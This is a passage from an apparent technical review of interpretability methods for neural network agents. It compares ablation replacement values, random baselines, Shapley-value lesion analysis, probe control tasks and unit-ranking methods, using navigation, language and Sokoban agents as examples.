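Ablation experiments on other networks have had mixed results. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks that solve sudokus and mazes. Linear probes could decode many of the task's variables, yet ablating the probes' directions did about as much damage as ablating random ones. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) found the opposite for recurrent navigation agents. Starting an agent with a memory state that already encoded the solution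 cut the typical solving time from about 250 steps to 50. Masking the memory dimensions most correlated with the task removed this benefit, while masking the least correlated ones preserved it. We therefore need to test whether an agent uses what a probe can decode for each agent and concept.

### Ways to remove a unit

To ablate a unit in a GRU, a researcher overwrites the unit's value after every update, before the final layer uses it to choose an action and before the next update uses it to compute a new hidden state. The agent's weights stay the same. The researcher's main decision is which replacement value to use.

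Zero is the simplest replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a network. Suppose a unit stays between 0.7 and 0.9, with an average of 0.8. Setting it to zero moves it at least 0.7 from any value it normally takes, so the agent may do worse even if the unit's variation carried no information. Setting it to 0.8 also removes the variation but moves the unit by at most 0.1. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation disrupted the network so much that the researchers had to keep more of it intact to preserve its performance.

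Dwivedi and colleagues used mean ablation, fixing each chosen unit at its average activity over the training episodes. If those episodes were the human-steered recordings, the average may differ somewhat from the unit's average when the agent steers, and the constant itself could then affect behaviour. Mean ablation also does almost nothing to a nearly constant unit such as 311, however highly SHAP ranks it.

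The mean can be an unusual value too. A unit that switches between −0.9 and 0.9 may average 0, a value it never takes. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) therefore tests replacing each activation with its most common value. Resampling takes a value from a different input, so each value is realistic, but the replacement adds noise. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the constant that harms the model's performance least. Any remaining harm is easier to attribute to lost information than to a badly chosen constant.

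The choice of replacement value may affect how much damage an ablation does more than it affects which units rank as most important. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) studied networks that predict the next frame of a video game. Zero and mean ablation ranked parts of the encoded screen in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.93). Repeating an ablation with a second replacement value would show whether the same holds for an agent's hidden units.

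### Comparing with random units

Even a random change to a network can alter its behaviour, so the effect of ablating top-ranked units should be compared with that of random changes. *Reading the Room* (2026) edited a recurrent model's hidden state along a direction found by a probe. This flipped one of the agent's decisions 82% of the time, while random edits of the same size flipped it 25% of the time on average. The paper tried 50 random directions, which also showed how much their effects varied. It repeated the test on five separately trained models, and the effect of the probe's direction on the decision stood out from the random edits in only three. Checking iSEE's results across separately trained agents would require training more of them.

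The random units should also vary about as much as the top-ranked ones. Fixing a nearly constant unit at its mean changes almost nothing, so a random set full of such units would make almost any other set look important. Matching the sets by standard deviation would remove this bias.

A second safeguard is to measure behaviour that should stay the same. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the language model still answered "True" or "False" after each ablation. An agent that has lost only its information about target visibility should still avoid walls and furniture. If it starts bumping into them, the ablation has removed something else as well.

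### Removing target-visibility and reachability units in ObjectNav

For ObjectNav, Dwivedi and colleagues ablated the agent with the ResNet18 encoder, which found its target in 45.8% of episodes. They removed up to 50 units from the list for target visibility, the list for reachability straight ahead, or a random selection. They measured success, episode length and SPL, which stands for success weighted by path length:

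SPL = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> S<sub>i</sub> × ℓ<sub>i</sub> / max(p<sub>i</sub>, ℓ<sub>i</sub>)

N is the number of episodes, S<sub>i</sub> is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the length of the shortest route, and p<sub>i</sub> is the length of the agent's route. An agent that walks 8 metres to a target 4 metres away scores 0.5 for that episode. The intact agent's SPL was 0.23, so its successful episodes scored about 0.5 on average.

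Removing the 10 units that SHAP ranked highest for target visibility reduced SPL much more than removing 50 random units or 50 reachability units. The success rate began to fall only as more target-visibility units were removed. This is the best evidence in the iSEE paper that SHAP can find units an agent uses.

Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that the agent became worse at identifying targets and so took longer to find them. An ObjectNav agent has to end the episode itself, so it may instead have recognised the target but been slow to stop. Timing how long it takes to stop after the target first comes into range would help separate these explanations. It is also unclear whether the units matter because they encode target visibility. They might also encode the target's distance or direction, and fixing a unit at its mean removes all the information it carries.

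Removing reachability units lowered SPL by less and, unexpectedly, raised the success rate. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the agent explored more. This would fit both results, because longer routes lower SPL but give the agent more chances to come across the target. The ablation may instead have made the agent less likely to stop too early. Comparing how many failed episodes end with a mistaken stop before and after the ablation would test this.

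### Six units in PointNav

The PointNav ablations used the agent with the small convolutional encoder, which succeeded in 87.8% of episodes with an SPL of 0.712. Removing 50 random units or 50 reachability units had almost no effect. But removing the top 50 units for distance from the starting point brought both success and SPL close to zero, and episodes ran to the limit of 500 steps.

Dwivedi and colleagues traced the collapse to the agent losing its information about where the goal was. Six of the 50 units were also among the top 50 for target distance, and removing only those six caused a drastic drop in performance. The collapse is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the agent relies on knowing how far it has come.

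The two lists share six units, which is close to what chance would produce. Two random lists of 50 units out of 512 share 50 × 50 / 512 = 4.9 units on average, and they share six or more about 36% of the time. The random sets must also have contained about five of the top 50 target-distance units on average, yet removing those sets did little damage. The damage therefore depends on which target-distance units the ablation removes. One of the six shared units is unit 406, which ranked 11th for distance from the start and whose activity rises as the agent approaches the target.

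A random set of 50 units has about a 10% chance of including any particular unit. If performance depends heavily on one or two units, a baseline of a few random sets could easily miss them and make random ablation look harmless.

Removing the other 44 units and leaving these six intact would complete the experiment. If the agent still navigated well, that would suggest it does not need the units that help only to predict distance from the start. The top unit on that list, 311, almost certainly contributed nothing to the collapse, since mean ablation barely changes its activation.

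The result may also have little to do with memory, since the six units could simply be passing along the goal reading that the agent receives at every step. Ablating them would then be much like disconnecting the location sensor.

### Removing units that ranked low for every concept

Dwivedi and colleagues also removed units that were not relevant for predicting any of the concepts the agents had learned. The table shows the results of removing 25% and 50% of these units.

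| | None removed | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNav success rate | 45.5% | 44.5% | 41.9% |
| ObjectNav SPL | 0.227 | 0.225 | 0.204 |
| PointNav success rate | 87.9% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| PointNav SPL | 0.714 | 0.659 | 0.314 |

In PointNav, removing half of the irrelevant units cut SPL by 56% and success by about a third. Successful routes also became less direct. The average SPL of a successful episode (SPL divided by the success rate) fell from 0.81 to 0.54. In ObjectNav, this average hardly changed, from 0.50 to 0.49.

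Dwivedi and colleagues think these units may encode concepts that they did not test. The damage could also come from redundancy. If several units carry copies of the goal's direction, the probe's trees may use one copy and leave the others with low SHAP values. The first 25% of removals would then leave enough copies for the agent to manage, and the next 25% would not. This would fit the results in PointNav, where success fell by 1.4 percentage points and then by another 28.7. But fixing so many units at once could also push the GRU into states it never normally reaches, which could produce the same pattern.

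A researcher could easily test the redundancy explanation on the public recordings by fitting new probes for target distance and direction using only the irrelevant units. If these probes were accurate, the units would contain information that the original ranking did not reflect.

Redundancy also makes it hard to interpret an ablation that has no effect. Dwivedi and colleagues found that removing 10% of the units did not affect performance and took this as a sign of redundancy, but the agent might simply not use those units. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating one unit of a language model hardly changed its predictions. The paper attributes this to training having spread each feature across many units, and recommends ablating the feature's direction instead, which removes it from all of them at once. For a hidden state h with mean μ, and a direction u of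 length 1, the ablated state is:

h′ = h − [(h − μ) · u] u

The term in square brackets measures how far the current state is from the mean along u. Subtracting it gives every state the same position along u. A researcher could take u from a linear probe for target visibility, but the subtraction would not remove information that the agent stores non-linearly or along other directions.

### Shapley values for the agent's performance

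Another way to deal with redundancy is to ablate many combinations of units and compute each unit's Shapley value from the results. Suppose h1 and h3 carry the same information, and an agent succeeds in 80% of episodes if at least one of them is intact but only 20% if both are ablated. Ablating either one alone makes no difference, so both look useless. Their Shapley values are 30 percentage points each, because restoring the first unit adds 60 points, restoring the second adds nothing, and the Shapley value averages over both orders.

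The formula is the same as in SHAP, but v(S) is now the agent's performance with the units in coalition S intact and the others ablated. Ablating one unit from an otherwise intact network measures its effect for only one coalition out of 2<sup>M−1</sup>, where M is the number of units. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) makes this point about paths through a network, and gives a small non-linear example in which disrupting one path at a time does not yield the Shapley values.

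This approach is older than SHAP. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues introduced it as multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA) in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004), and applied it to a model of the circuit that controls swimming in lampreys and to experiments that temporarily cooled parts of cats' brains. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) extended it to larger networks, including the controllers of simulated foraging agents produced by artificial evolution. These controllers had up to 100 elements.

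One of these early studies, *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, examined memory. Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin evolved agents that had to stand still on food for an exact number of steps before they could eat it. Each agent's recurrent network had ten units, so the Shapley values could be computed exactly from all 1,024 combinations of intact and ablated units. To ablate a unit, the researchers made it fire at random at its usual average rate, which removes its information much as mean ablation does. The Shapley values were spread more evenly across the units in agents that had to wait longer.

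Researchers can rarely test every combination of lesions in real animals. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, analysed how roundworms find chemicals after a laser has destroyed some of their sensory cells. They had results for 31 of the 256 combinations of eight cell pairs, so they trained a regression model to predict the rest. One pair, called ASH, had a negative Shapley value, meaning that on average the worms found the attractant more often without it. Other experiments had shown that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals. Likewise, if ablating iSEE's reachability units raised the agent's success rate, those units might still help the agent in ways that the success rate doesn't capture.

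### A unit that seems harmless to remove

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single ablations with MSA on their Space Invaders network, which has 19 units. The intact network scored 337 points on average, while random play scored 148. They estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the units.

Unit 0 had the highest Shapley value of any unit, yet ablating it alone hardly affected the score. This result is also puzzling because ablating the unit removes its connection to itself, along with ten others, and cutting only that connection did more damage than cutting any other.

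Unit 0 is the output for taking no action. Input unit −4 excites it, and the connection from unit 0 to itself inhibits it. Without this self-inhibition, unit 0 becomes too active, the agent keeps choosing to do nothing, and the score falls. Cutting the connection from unit −4 as well removes the excitation, so the agent plays normally again. That connection does no damage while the self-inhibition is intact, so single ablations did not reveal that it could be harmful, whereas MSA gave it a large negative value.

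This mechanism explains the results for the connections, but it doesn't fully explain why unit 0 itself has the highest value, since ablating the unit also removes its self-inhibition. The unit must raise the score in many of the combinations where other units are missing. This limits how useful the Shapley value is for understanding a working agent, because it averages over many heavily damaged networks, and most of a unit's value may come from conditions that never occur in the intact agent. A single ablation is a better guide to the effect of removing only that unit.

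### Larger networks and the cost of testing them

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the same idea to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern at different places in an image. They ablated filters by fixing them at their mean output and used accuracy as the payoff. Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 cut it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, it took about twice as many removals to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

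Many of the top 100 filters were in the early layers. All later layers depend on them, so a filter there can be critical without representing anything specific to one kind of object. To find more specialised filters, Ghorbani and Zou changed the payoff to the network's accuracy on images of one class, such as zebras. They first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 of the remaining filters badly damaged recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact.

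Changing the payoff could make the values for a navigation agent more informative too. SPL depends on everything the agent does. The payoff could instead be, for example, the share of episodes in which the agent stops promptly once the target is visible and within range, which would depend more directly on target visibility. Units credited under this payoff would be better candidates for the ones the agent uses to act on that concept.

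Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) introduced a general open-source Python package for MSA in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*. In one demonstration, they trained networks with 200 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. Removing the 40 most important units reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in networks trained without it. The number of units a network relies on can therefore depend on how it was trained as well as on the task. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses MSA to rank units in networks that learn several tasks in turn.

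The main obstacle is computing time, because every coalition requires another test of the network. Dixit and colleagues also analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 specialised subnetworks called experts. Sampling 1,000 orders of the experts took just under nine days on one A100 graphics processor.

Removing a 512-unit agent's units in 1,000 different orders would require testing about 512,000 ablated versions. At 100 episodes of up to 500 steps each, these tests would take up to 26 billion steps, about 85 times the 300 million for which Dwivedi and colleagues trained each agent. In their own analysis, Ghorbani and Zou stopped removing filters in a given order once the network no longer functioned, and they concentrated their samples on filters whose place in the top 100 was uncertain. Each change made the calculation roughly ten times faster. With similar speedups, analysing a navigation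 agent would take about as many steps as training it.

### Activity and causal contribution

Dwivedi and colleagues show unit 10's activity next to the agent's camera view. The activity is low when the bowl is far away and high when it is near. Such a plot shows what the unit responds to, but not how much it affects the agent's behaviour.

In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) tested how closely a unit's activity matches its influence. They used an echo state network, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. The network had 36 recurrent units and learned to continue a chaotic series of numbers. They applied MSA at every time step, with the network's output as the payoff, to measure how each unit's contribution changed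 over time.

A unit's activity was a poor guide to its contribution. Unit 32's activity barely varied, staying between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet the unit contributed heavily to the output. Across the 36 units, the correlation between activity and contribution ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, even among units with very similar activity.

The output weights partly explain this. The activity of the unit with the largest weight varied little, but its contribution varied widely, while the unit with the smallest weight showed the reverse. Fakhar and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with 50 random seeds.

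Non-linear processing adds to the difference. Suppose two units feed into tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. If the first unit is 1 and the second is 0, the output is 0.76 and all of it is due to the first unit. If the second unit rises to 2, the output is 0.995 and the first unit's Shapley value falls to 0.40:

φ<sub>1</sub> = ½[tanh(1) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(3) − tanh(2)] = ½(0.762 + 0.031) = 0.40

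The first unit's activity has not changed, but its contribution has almost halved because of what the other unit is doing.

The echo state network's unit 32 is a reason not to dismiss iSEE's unit 311 just because it hardly varies. But the comparison is limited because unit 32's range is about 100 times unit 311's standard deviation. The echo state network also feeds its output back into itself while generating a chaotic series, so small changes can grow quickly. A navigation agent has a feedback loop too, since one different turn changes every later camera frame, but it can often correct a small error on the next step. Checking the size of the output weights and ablating unit 311 would show whether it matters.

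A unit's contribution to the output also differs from its contribution to performance. A unit could strongly influence how often an agent turns left without affecting how often it reaches the goal. Fakhar and colleagues regard the two measures as complementary. For a navigation agent, the payoff would be the action probabilities when measuring contribution to the output, and success or SPL when measuring contribution to performance.

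### Two uses of Shapley values

SHAP and MSA use the same formula to answer different questions:

| | SHAP on a probe | MSA on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it divides | The probe's prediction of a concept, relative to its average | The agent's performance or output |
| What it removes | A unit's value from the probe's input | A unit's information from the running agent |
| Cost | Seconds to fit the probe, then exact values from recordings | A new test of the agent for every coalition, usually with sampling |
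| What a high value supports | This probe relies on the unit to predict the concept | The unit contributes to this outcome, on average over coalitions |

MSA does not identify what a unit represents. As Dixit and colleagues note, it also doesn't explain how a unit contributes. A unit with a high value for SPL might carry the target's direction, inhibit a harmful output, or keep other units in their normal range.

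A researcher could combine the two methods by using SHAP to choose 20 units that help predict target visibility, then running MSA on those 20 while leaving the other 492 intact. With 1,000 orders, this would mean testing about 20,000 ablated agents instead of 512,000. But if a unit outside the list carries the same information as one on it, the agent can keep using the outside unit, and the listed unit will get no credit. The list would therefore need to include units whose activity closely tracks that of the top 20, even if their own SHAP values are near zero.

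## Comparisons of unit-ranking methods

In the iSEE ablations, Dwivedi and colleagues compared SHAP's top units with random ones. Their results suggest that SHAP can do better than random selection, but not that it does better than a simpler ranking. No published study appears to compare SHAP with other rankings on an agent's hidden units. The closest evidence comes from language models, where researchers have compared several rankings but not SHAP, and from a comparison that included SHAP on a model that makes predictions from tabular data.

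Nobody knows the correct order of the units in advance, so researchers usually score a ranking by the accuracy of a probe that receives only the top-ranked units.

### Probe quality and ranking quality

The accuracy of a probe trained on the top-ranked units depends on the probe as well as the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated these two effects. They studied how a multilingual version of BERT, a language model that represents each word with 768 units per layer, encodes grammatical properties such as gender, number and tense. They used nine languages, 13 properties and three layers, but only 156 combinations of these were possible because not every language has every property.

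They compared three rankings:

- Linear: train a linear probe and rank the units by the size of their weights.
- Gaussian: fit a probe that assumes normally distributed activations, then add units one at a time, always choosing the one that helps this probe most.
- Difference of means: average each unit's activation separately for each label, and rank the units by how far these averages differ. This ranking needs no probe.

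Antverg and Belinkov tested each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe, then repeated the test with the rankings reversed and with the units in random order. In almost half of the configurations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, with either probe. In the rest, the probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed units than the linear probe with its own top units. In other cases, the Gaussian probe modelled the activations so badly that the linear probe did better even when the linear probe used random or reversed units.

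A fair comparison of unit rankings uses the same probe for each. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking when it received few units, but better with its own ranking when it received many.

Probes can also reach high accuracy on random units, so accuracy on the top-ranked units is hard to interpret without a random baseline. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to decide whether a word belonged to a given part of speech, with chance accuracy at 50%. The probes reached 81% accuracy with 30 random units from BERT and 92% with 100 random units, compared with 96% for the top 100 units ranked by difference of means. If a probe predicted target visibility well from SHAP's top 50 units, a researcher would still need to compare it with a probe trained on 50 random units.

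### Control tasks and selectivity

Control tasks measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

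| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate, but the neural-network probe can memorise far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the representation. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

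Antverg and Belinkov's Gaussian probe was less selective than their linear one, which suggests that part of its accuracy came from memorising words rather than from choosing better units.

Choosing fewer units can itself raise selectivity. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) ranked units by the weights of a linear probe. On ELMo, a recurrent language model, reducing the probe's input from all 3,072 units to the top 368 lowered its accuracy at identifying parts of speech from 96.5% to 96.2% and raised selectivity from 19.8 to 38.5. But a probe with fewer inputs has less capacity to memorise, whichever units it receives, so the gain doesn't by itself show that the ranking was good.

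Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but has only one label in a control task. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises labels, which makes the task very different from the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that would rank as the least selective of those tested if judged by control tasks, although the paper's other evidence suggested otherwise. Its explanation is that a representation can still help a probe predict random labels. A representation that identifies each word clearly makes any labelling of words easier to learn.

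A navigation agent has no vocabulary, so a researcher has to assign random labels to something other than words. One option is position in a sequence, which *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses when probing language models' hidden states at different points in a chain of reasoning. In one control, all states at the same position get the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by detecting position. Another control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this second control by an average of 0.28 in ROC AUC for one language model and 0.26 for another, so they were detecting more than position.

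For an agent, the equivalent of position is the step number. A researcher could give each block of 25 steps a random label, the same in every episode, and train a probe to predict it. The SHAP ranking for this control would show which units track elapsed time. If unit 311 led both this ranking and the one for distance from the starting point, it would probably be tracking elapsed time. Random labels for locations would not work with iSEE's data, because the validation rooms contain no locations from training, so even a probe that had memorised every training label would have to guess.

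### Difference of means

A ranking can do well with probes and still miss the units that the model uses. To test for use, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top units and looked at the words the model then predicted. Ablation had little effect. They could set about 400 of the 768 units in an early layer to zero without changing the error rate in most configurations. So they shifted the units towards the values typical of a different label:

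h<sub>i</sub>′ = h<sub>i</sub> + α<sub>i</sub>(m<sub>i</sub><sup>new</sup> − m<sub>i</sub><sup>old</sup>)

Here h<sub>i</sub> is the activation of unit i, the two m terms are its average activations for the new and old labels, and α<sub>i</sub> is larger for higher-ranked units, up to 8. If the intervention works, the model predicts the same dictionary word with a different grammatical ending.

For gender in Spanish, shifting the top 50 units by difference of means raised the error rate to 49%, and 37% of all predictions had the intended error. Setting the same 50 units to zero gave an error rate of 1% and no intended errors. Based on ablation alone, these units would have seemed hardly to matter.

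With multilingual BERT, the difference-of-means ranking usually produced more intended errors than the linear and Gaussian rankings, and needed fewer units. For grammatical number in Spanish, in the last layer, it reached 40% intended errors with 80 units, compared with 23% for the linear ranking with 150 units and 16% for the Gaussian ranking with 140. Its lead was much less clear with XLM-R, another language model. For English tense in the middle layer of XLM-R, the linear ranking reached 34%, compared with 9% for the difference of means.

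The test also somewhat favours ranking by difference of means. The intervention shifts each unit in proportion to the difference between its averages, so this ranking selects the units that move furthest. The XLM-R results show that larger shifts don't guarantee success, but a fairer test would move the representation by the same total amount for every ranking.

Neither Antverg and Belinkov nor Fan and colleagues included SHAP in their comparisons, so it is useful to compare the methods on the kinds of unit described earlier. Another possible score is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the concept.

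| Kind of unit | Difference of means | Mutual information | SHAP on a tree probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy that the probe does not use | Full credit | Full credit | None |
| Informative only together with another unit | None | None | Credit |
| Carries only noise that the probe subtracts from another unit | None | None | Credit |
| Informative but nearly constant | Almost none | Credit | Credit |

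Each method misses something that another one finds. The difference of means would have ranked iSEE's unit 311 near the bottom, because the averages of two equal-sized groups can differ by at most two standard deviations, which is about 0.00014 for this unit.

The difference of means takes seconds to compute for 512 units, so it is worth reporting alongside SHAP. Units near the top of both rankings would be the best candidates for ablation. The table shows the likely explanations for a unit that is near the top of only one.

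### Agreement between rankings

Fan and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a score by comparing the methods with each other. They assumed that a unit is more likely to matter if different methods select it, and scored each of six methods by how well its top units matched the combined choice of the other five. On BERT, the difference of means scored 0.53, three linear probes with different penalties on their weights scored between 0.36 and 0.51, and a random ranking scored 0.02. Scores this far above random suggest that the methods detect something real.

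Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the methods are similar. Three of the six methods were linear probes, and one of these used a mixture of the other two's penalties. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and lower the score of a method that finds different but equally valid units. SHAP on a tree probe could be such a method because it can credit units that are informative only in combination, so a low agreement score would not show that it had picked the wrong units.

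### SHAP against a search of every unit

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) included SHAP in its comparison. The study used TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. The network had 12 layers of 192 units, or 2,304 in total. Using records from a hospital emergency department, it predicted outcomes such as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. The concepts were diagnostic codes, ranging from broad groups such as transport accidents to specific conditions such as cardiogenic shock.

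For each concept, Knauer and Rodner trained a logistic regression on the units' activations and selected the unit with the highest average absolute interventional SHAP value. In a second method, optimal probing, they trained a separate logistic regression on each unit and selected the unit whose regression predicted the concept best.

They compared these choices with a search that calculated the mutual information between every unit and every concept. It scored each pair on two measures. Surprisal measures how highly the unit ranks for the concept:

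surprisal = −ln(r/N)

Here N is the number of units and r is the unit's rank by mutual information. The other measure, which they also call selectivity, is the unit's surprisal for this concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts. It is high for a unit that specialises in one concept, and does not involve control tasks.

Suppose a unit in a 512-unit agent ranks first for target visibility and 256th for each of two other concepts. Its surprisals are 6.24, 0.69 and 0.69, so its selectivity for visibility is 0.82. If it instead ranked fifth for one of the other two concepts, its selectivity for visibility would fall to 0.54.

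The search found pairs of units that were at least as good as SHAP's selection on both measures and better on at least one. This result follows largely from the design. The search scored every possible pair on these two measures, so no other method could select a pair that beat its best ones. Optimal probing also did worse than the search, although it tests every unit.

SHAP selected the unit with the most influence on the probe for one concept, regardless of what that unit did for other concepts, whereas the search could select a less informative unit if it was more specialised. For transfers to intensive care, the search's best pair linked a unit to congenital malformations with a surprisal of 6.13 and a selectivity of 0.73. That surprisal means the unit ranked fifth out of 2,304, so four other units were at least as informative about the concept.

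*ConceptTracer*, a follow-up by Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), used a newer version of TabPFN, dropped rare concepts, and replaced surprisal with the mutual information itself. SHAP recovered some of the best pairs but missed the most selective ones. Knauer and colleagues conclude that finding the most salient and selective pairs requires an exhaustive search. That is true for their two measures, but neither study tested whether SHAP is worse at finding the units a network uses.

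Both studies also used linear probes, so SHAP could not find units that are informative only in combination. A better test for iSEE would take the top 10 units for target visibility from SHAP, mutual information and the difference of means, ablate each set in the running agent, and compare the drop in SPL on the same episodes. None of the three methods uses this drop to rank units.

An exhaustive search is still a useful addition because it takes little compute. For an agent like those in iSEE, with 512 units and about 40 concepts, there are only about 20,000 unit-concept pairs to score. The search would also show whether a unit ranks highly for several concepts, which is hard to judge from SHAP values alone because their scale differs between concepts.

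### One unit, several concepts

A separate ranking for each concept can make a unit look more specialised than it is. One way to avoid this is the reverse search mentioned earlier, which starts with a unit and looks for a matching concept. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) applies this search to agents that play blackjack or land a simulated spacecraft. Each agent had three layers of 64 units, and the search was run on the last layer before the output.

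The method counts a unit as active when its value is above zero, then looks for the best-matching formula of up to five steps. It scores each match by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of states where the unit is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. Unit 19 of the landing agent matched "left leg and right leg touching the ground" with a score of 0.984.

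Unit 41 scored 0.999 with a much longer formula, which includes high altitude, fast sideways movement, and moderate sideways movement with the right leg off the ground. Jiang and colleagues interpret it as a detector of "high-energy" states. But moderate sideways movement covers speeds from −0.34 to 0.48, which probably includes most of a normal descent, so the unit may just be active during most of the flight. A broad formula scores well for such a unit. For example, a formula that is always true would score 0.95 for a unit active in 95% of states.

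To test whether the formulas explain the agent's decisions, Jiang and colleagues changed the state of the game. Unit 5 responds when the lander is to the right of the landing pad and favours firing the left engine. When they moved the lander to the left of the pad, the unit's value fell from 4.00 to −4.48 and the agent fired the main engine instead. This confirms what the unit responds to, but not that the unit caused the switch in engines, because moving the lander also changes the values of other units. A researcher could test that by changing only unit 5 and leaving the lander where it was.

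The match between units and formulas also got worse as Jiang and colleagues widened the layers, though the larger agents earned similar rewards. They attribute this to the agent's knowledge spreading over more units. The method may therefore work less well on a GRU with 512 units than on their 64-unit layers.

Rare concepts are a further difficulty. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on how far a measured match between a unit and a concept can differ from the true one. If the match is a ROC AUC, the limit for a single concept is:

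√[ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)]

In this formula, n is the number of independent samples, ρ is the share of samples where the concept is present, and δ is the accepted risk of a larger error. For the limit to hold for several concepts at once, δ must be divided by the number of concepts. With 40 concepts, an overall risk of 5%, and a target visible in 2% of 20,000 independent samples, the limit is about 0.10. But iSEE's 20,000 validation steps are not independent. If they are equivalent to about 400 independent samples, the limit is 0.69, which is more than the difference between a chance score and a perfect one. Real errors are usually smaller than these worst-case limits, but a rare concept still needs many episodes.

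### Concepts spread over many units

When many units each carry a little information, their order in a ranking means almost nothing. Suppose visibility is coded as 1 or −1, and each of 50 units has an activation equal to this value plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. One unit predicts visibility correctly 58% of the time, five units together 67%, and all 50 together 92%. The units are equally useful, so chance alone determines which five rank highest, and those five miss most of the information.

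Comparing top-ranked units with random and bottom-ranked ones can show whether a ranking is informative. Durrani and colleagues kept 20% of the units in a trained probe's input and set the rest to zero. The ranking was informative for parts of speech in ELMo, where accuracy was 83% with the top units, 31% with random ones and 16% with the bottom ones. It was nearly useless for a more complex grammatical task in a transformer version of ELMo, where the figures were 71%, 68% and 67%.

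A linear probe's direction can describe a concept spread across many units better than a list of units can, because it gives every unit a weight. Bush and colleagues used such directions to change the plans of their Sokoban agent. The agent has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each, and a channel is a unit that repeats at every square of the board. Their probes read a layer's 32 values at one square and predicted, for example, from which side the agent would next step onto it. Each possible answer had its own direction, a list of 32 weights.

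They built levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent normally chose the short one. They then added the direction for "never" at squares on the short route and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. In one set of 200 levels the routes were paths for the agent itself, and in another set they were paths for a box.

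| Layer | Agent's path: probe direction | Agent's path: random direction | Box's path: probe direction | Box's path: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent followed the plan that the researchers had added, which is stronger evidence than decoding accuracy. But the results for random directions varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so a single random direction would have been a poor baseline.

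Single channels worked at least as well as directions in this type of agent. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of a similar Sokoban agent by hand. They found 20 that show where boxes will move and 10 that show where the agent will move. They tested these channels by trying to make the agent take a different next action. Changing the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probe directions. For the agent's own movement, the success rates were 53.2% and 20.7%.

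A short SHAP ranking could still be misleading for this agent. Each direction of box movement has between three and six channels, some for moves that are about to happen and some for later ones, and a probe could use only one of them. Another 29 channels combine two or more directions and would probably appear in several rankings. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 channels.

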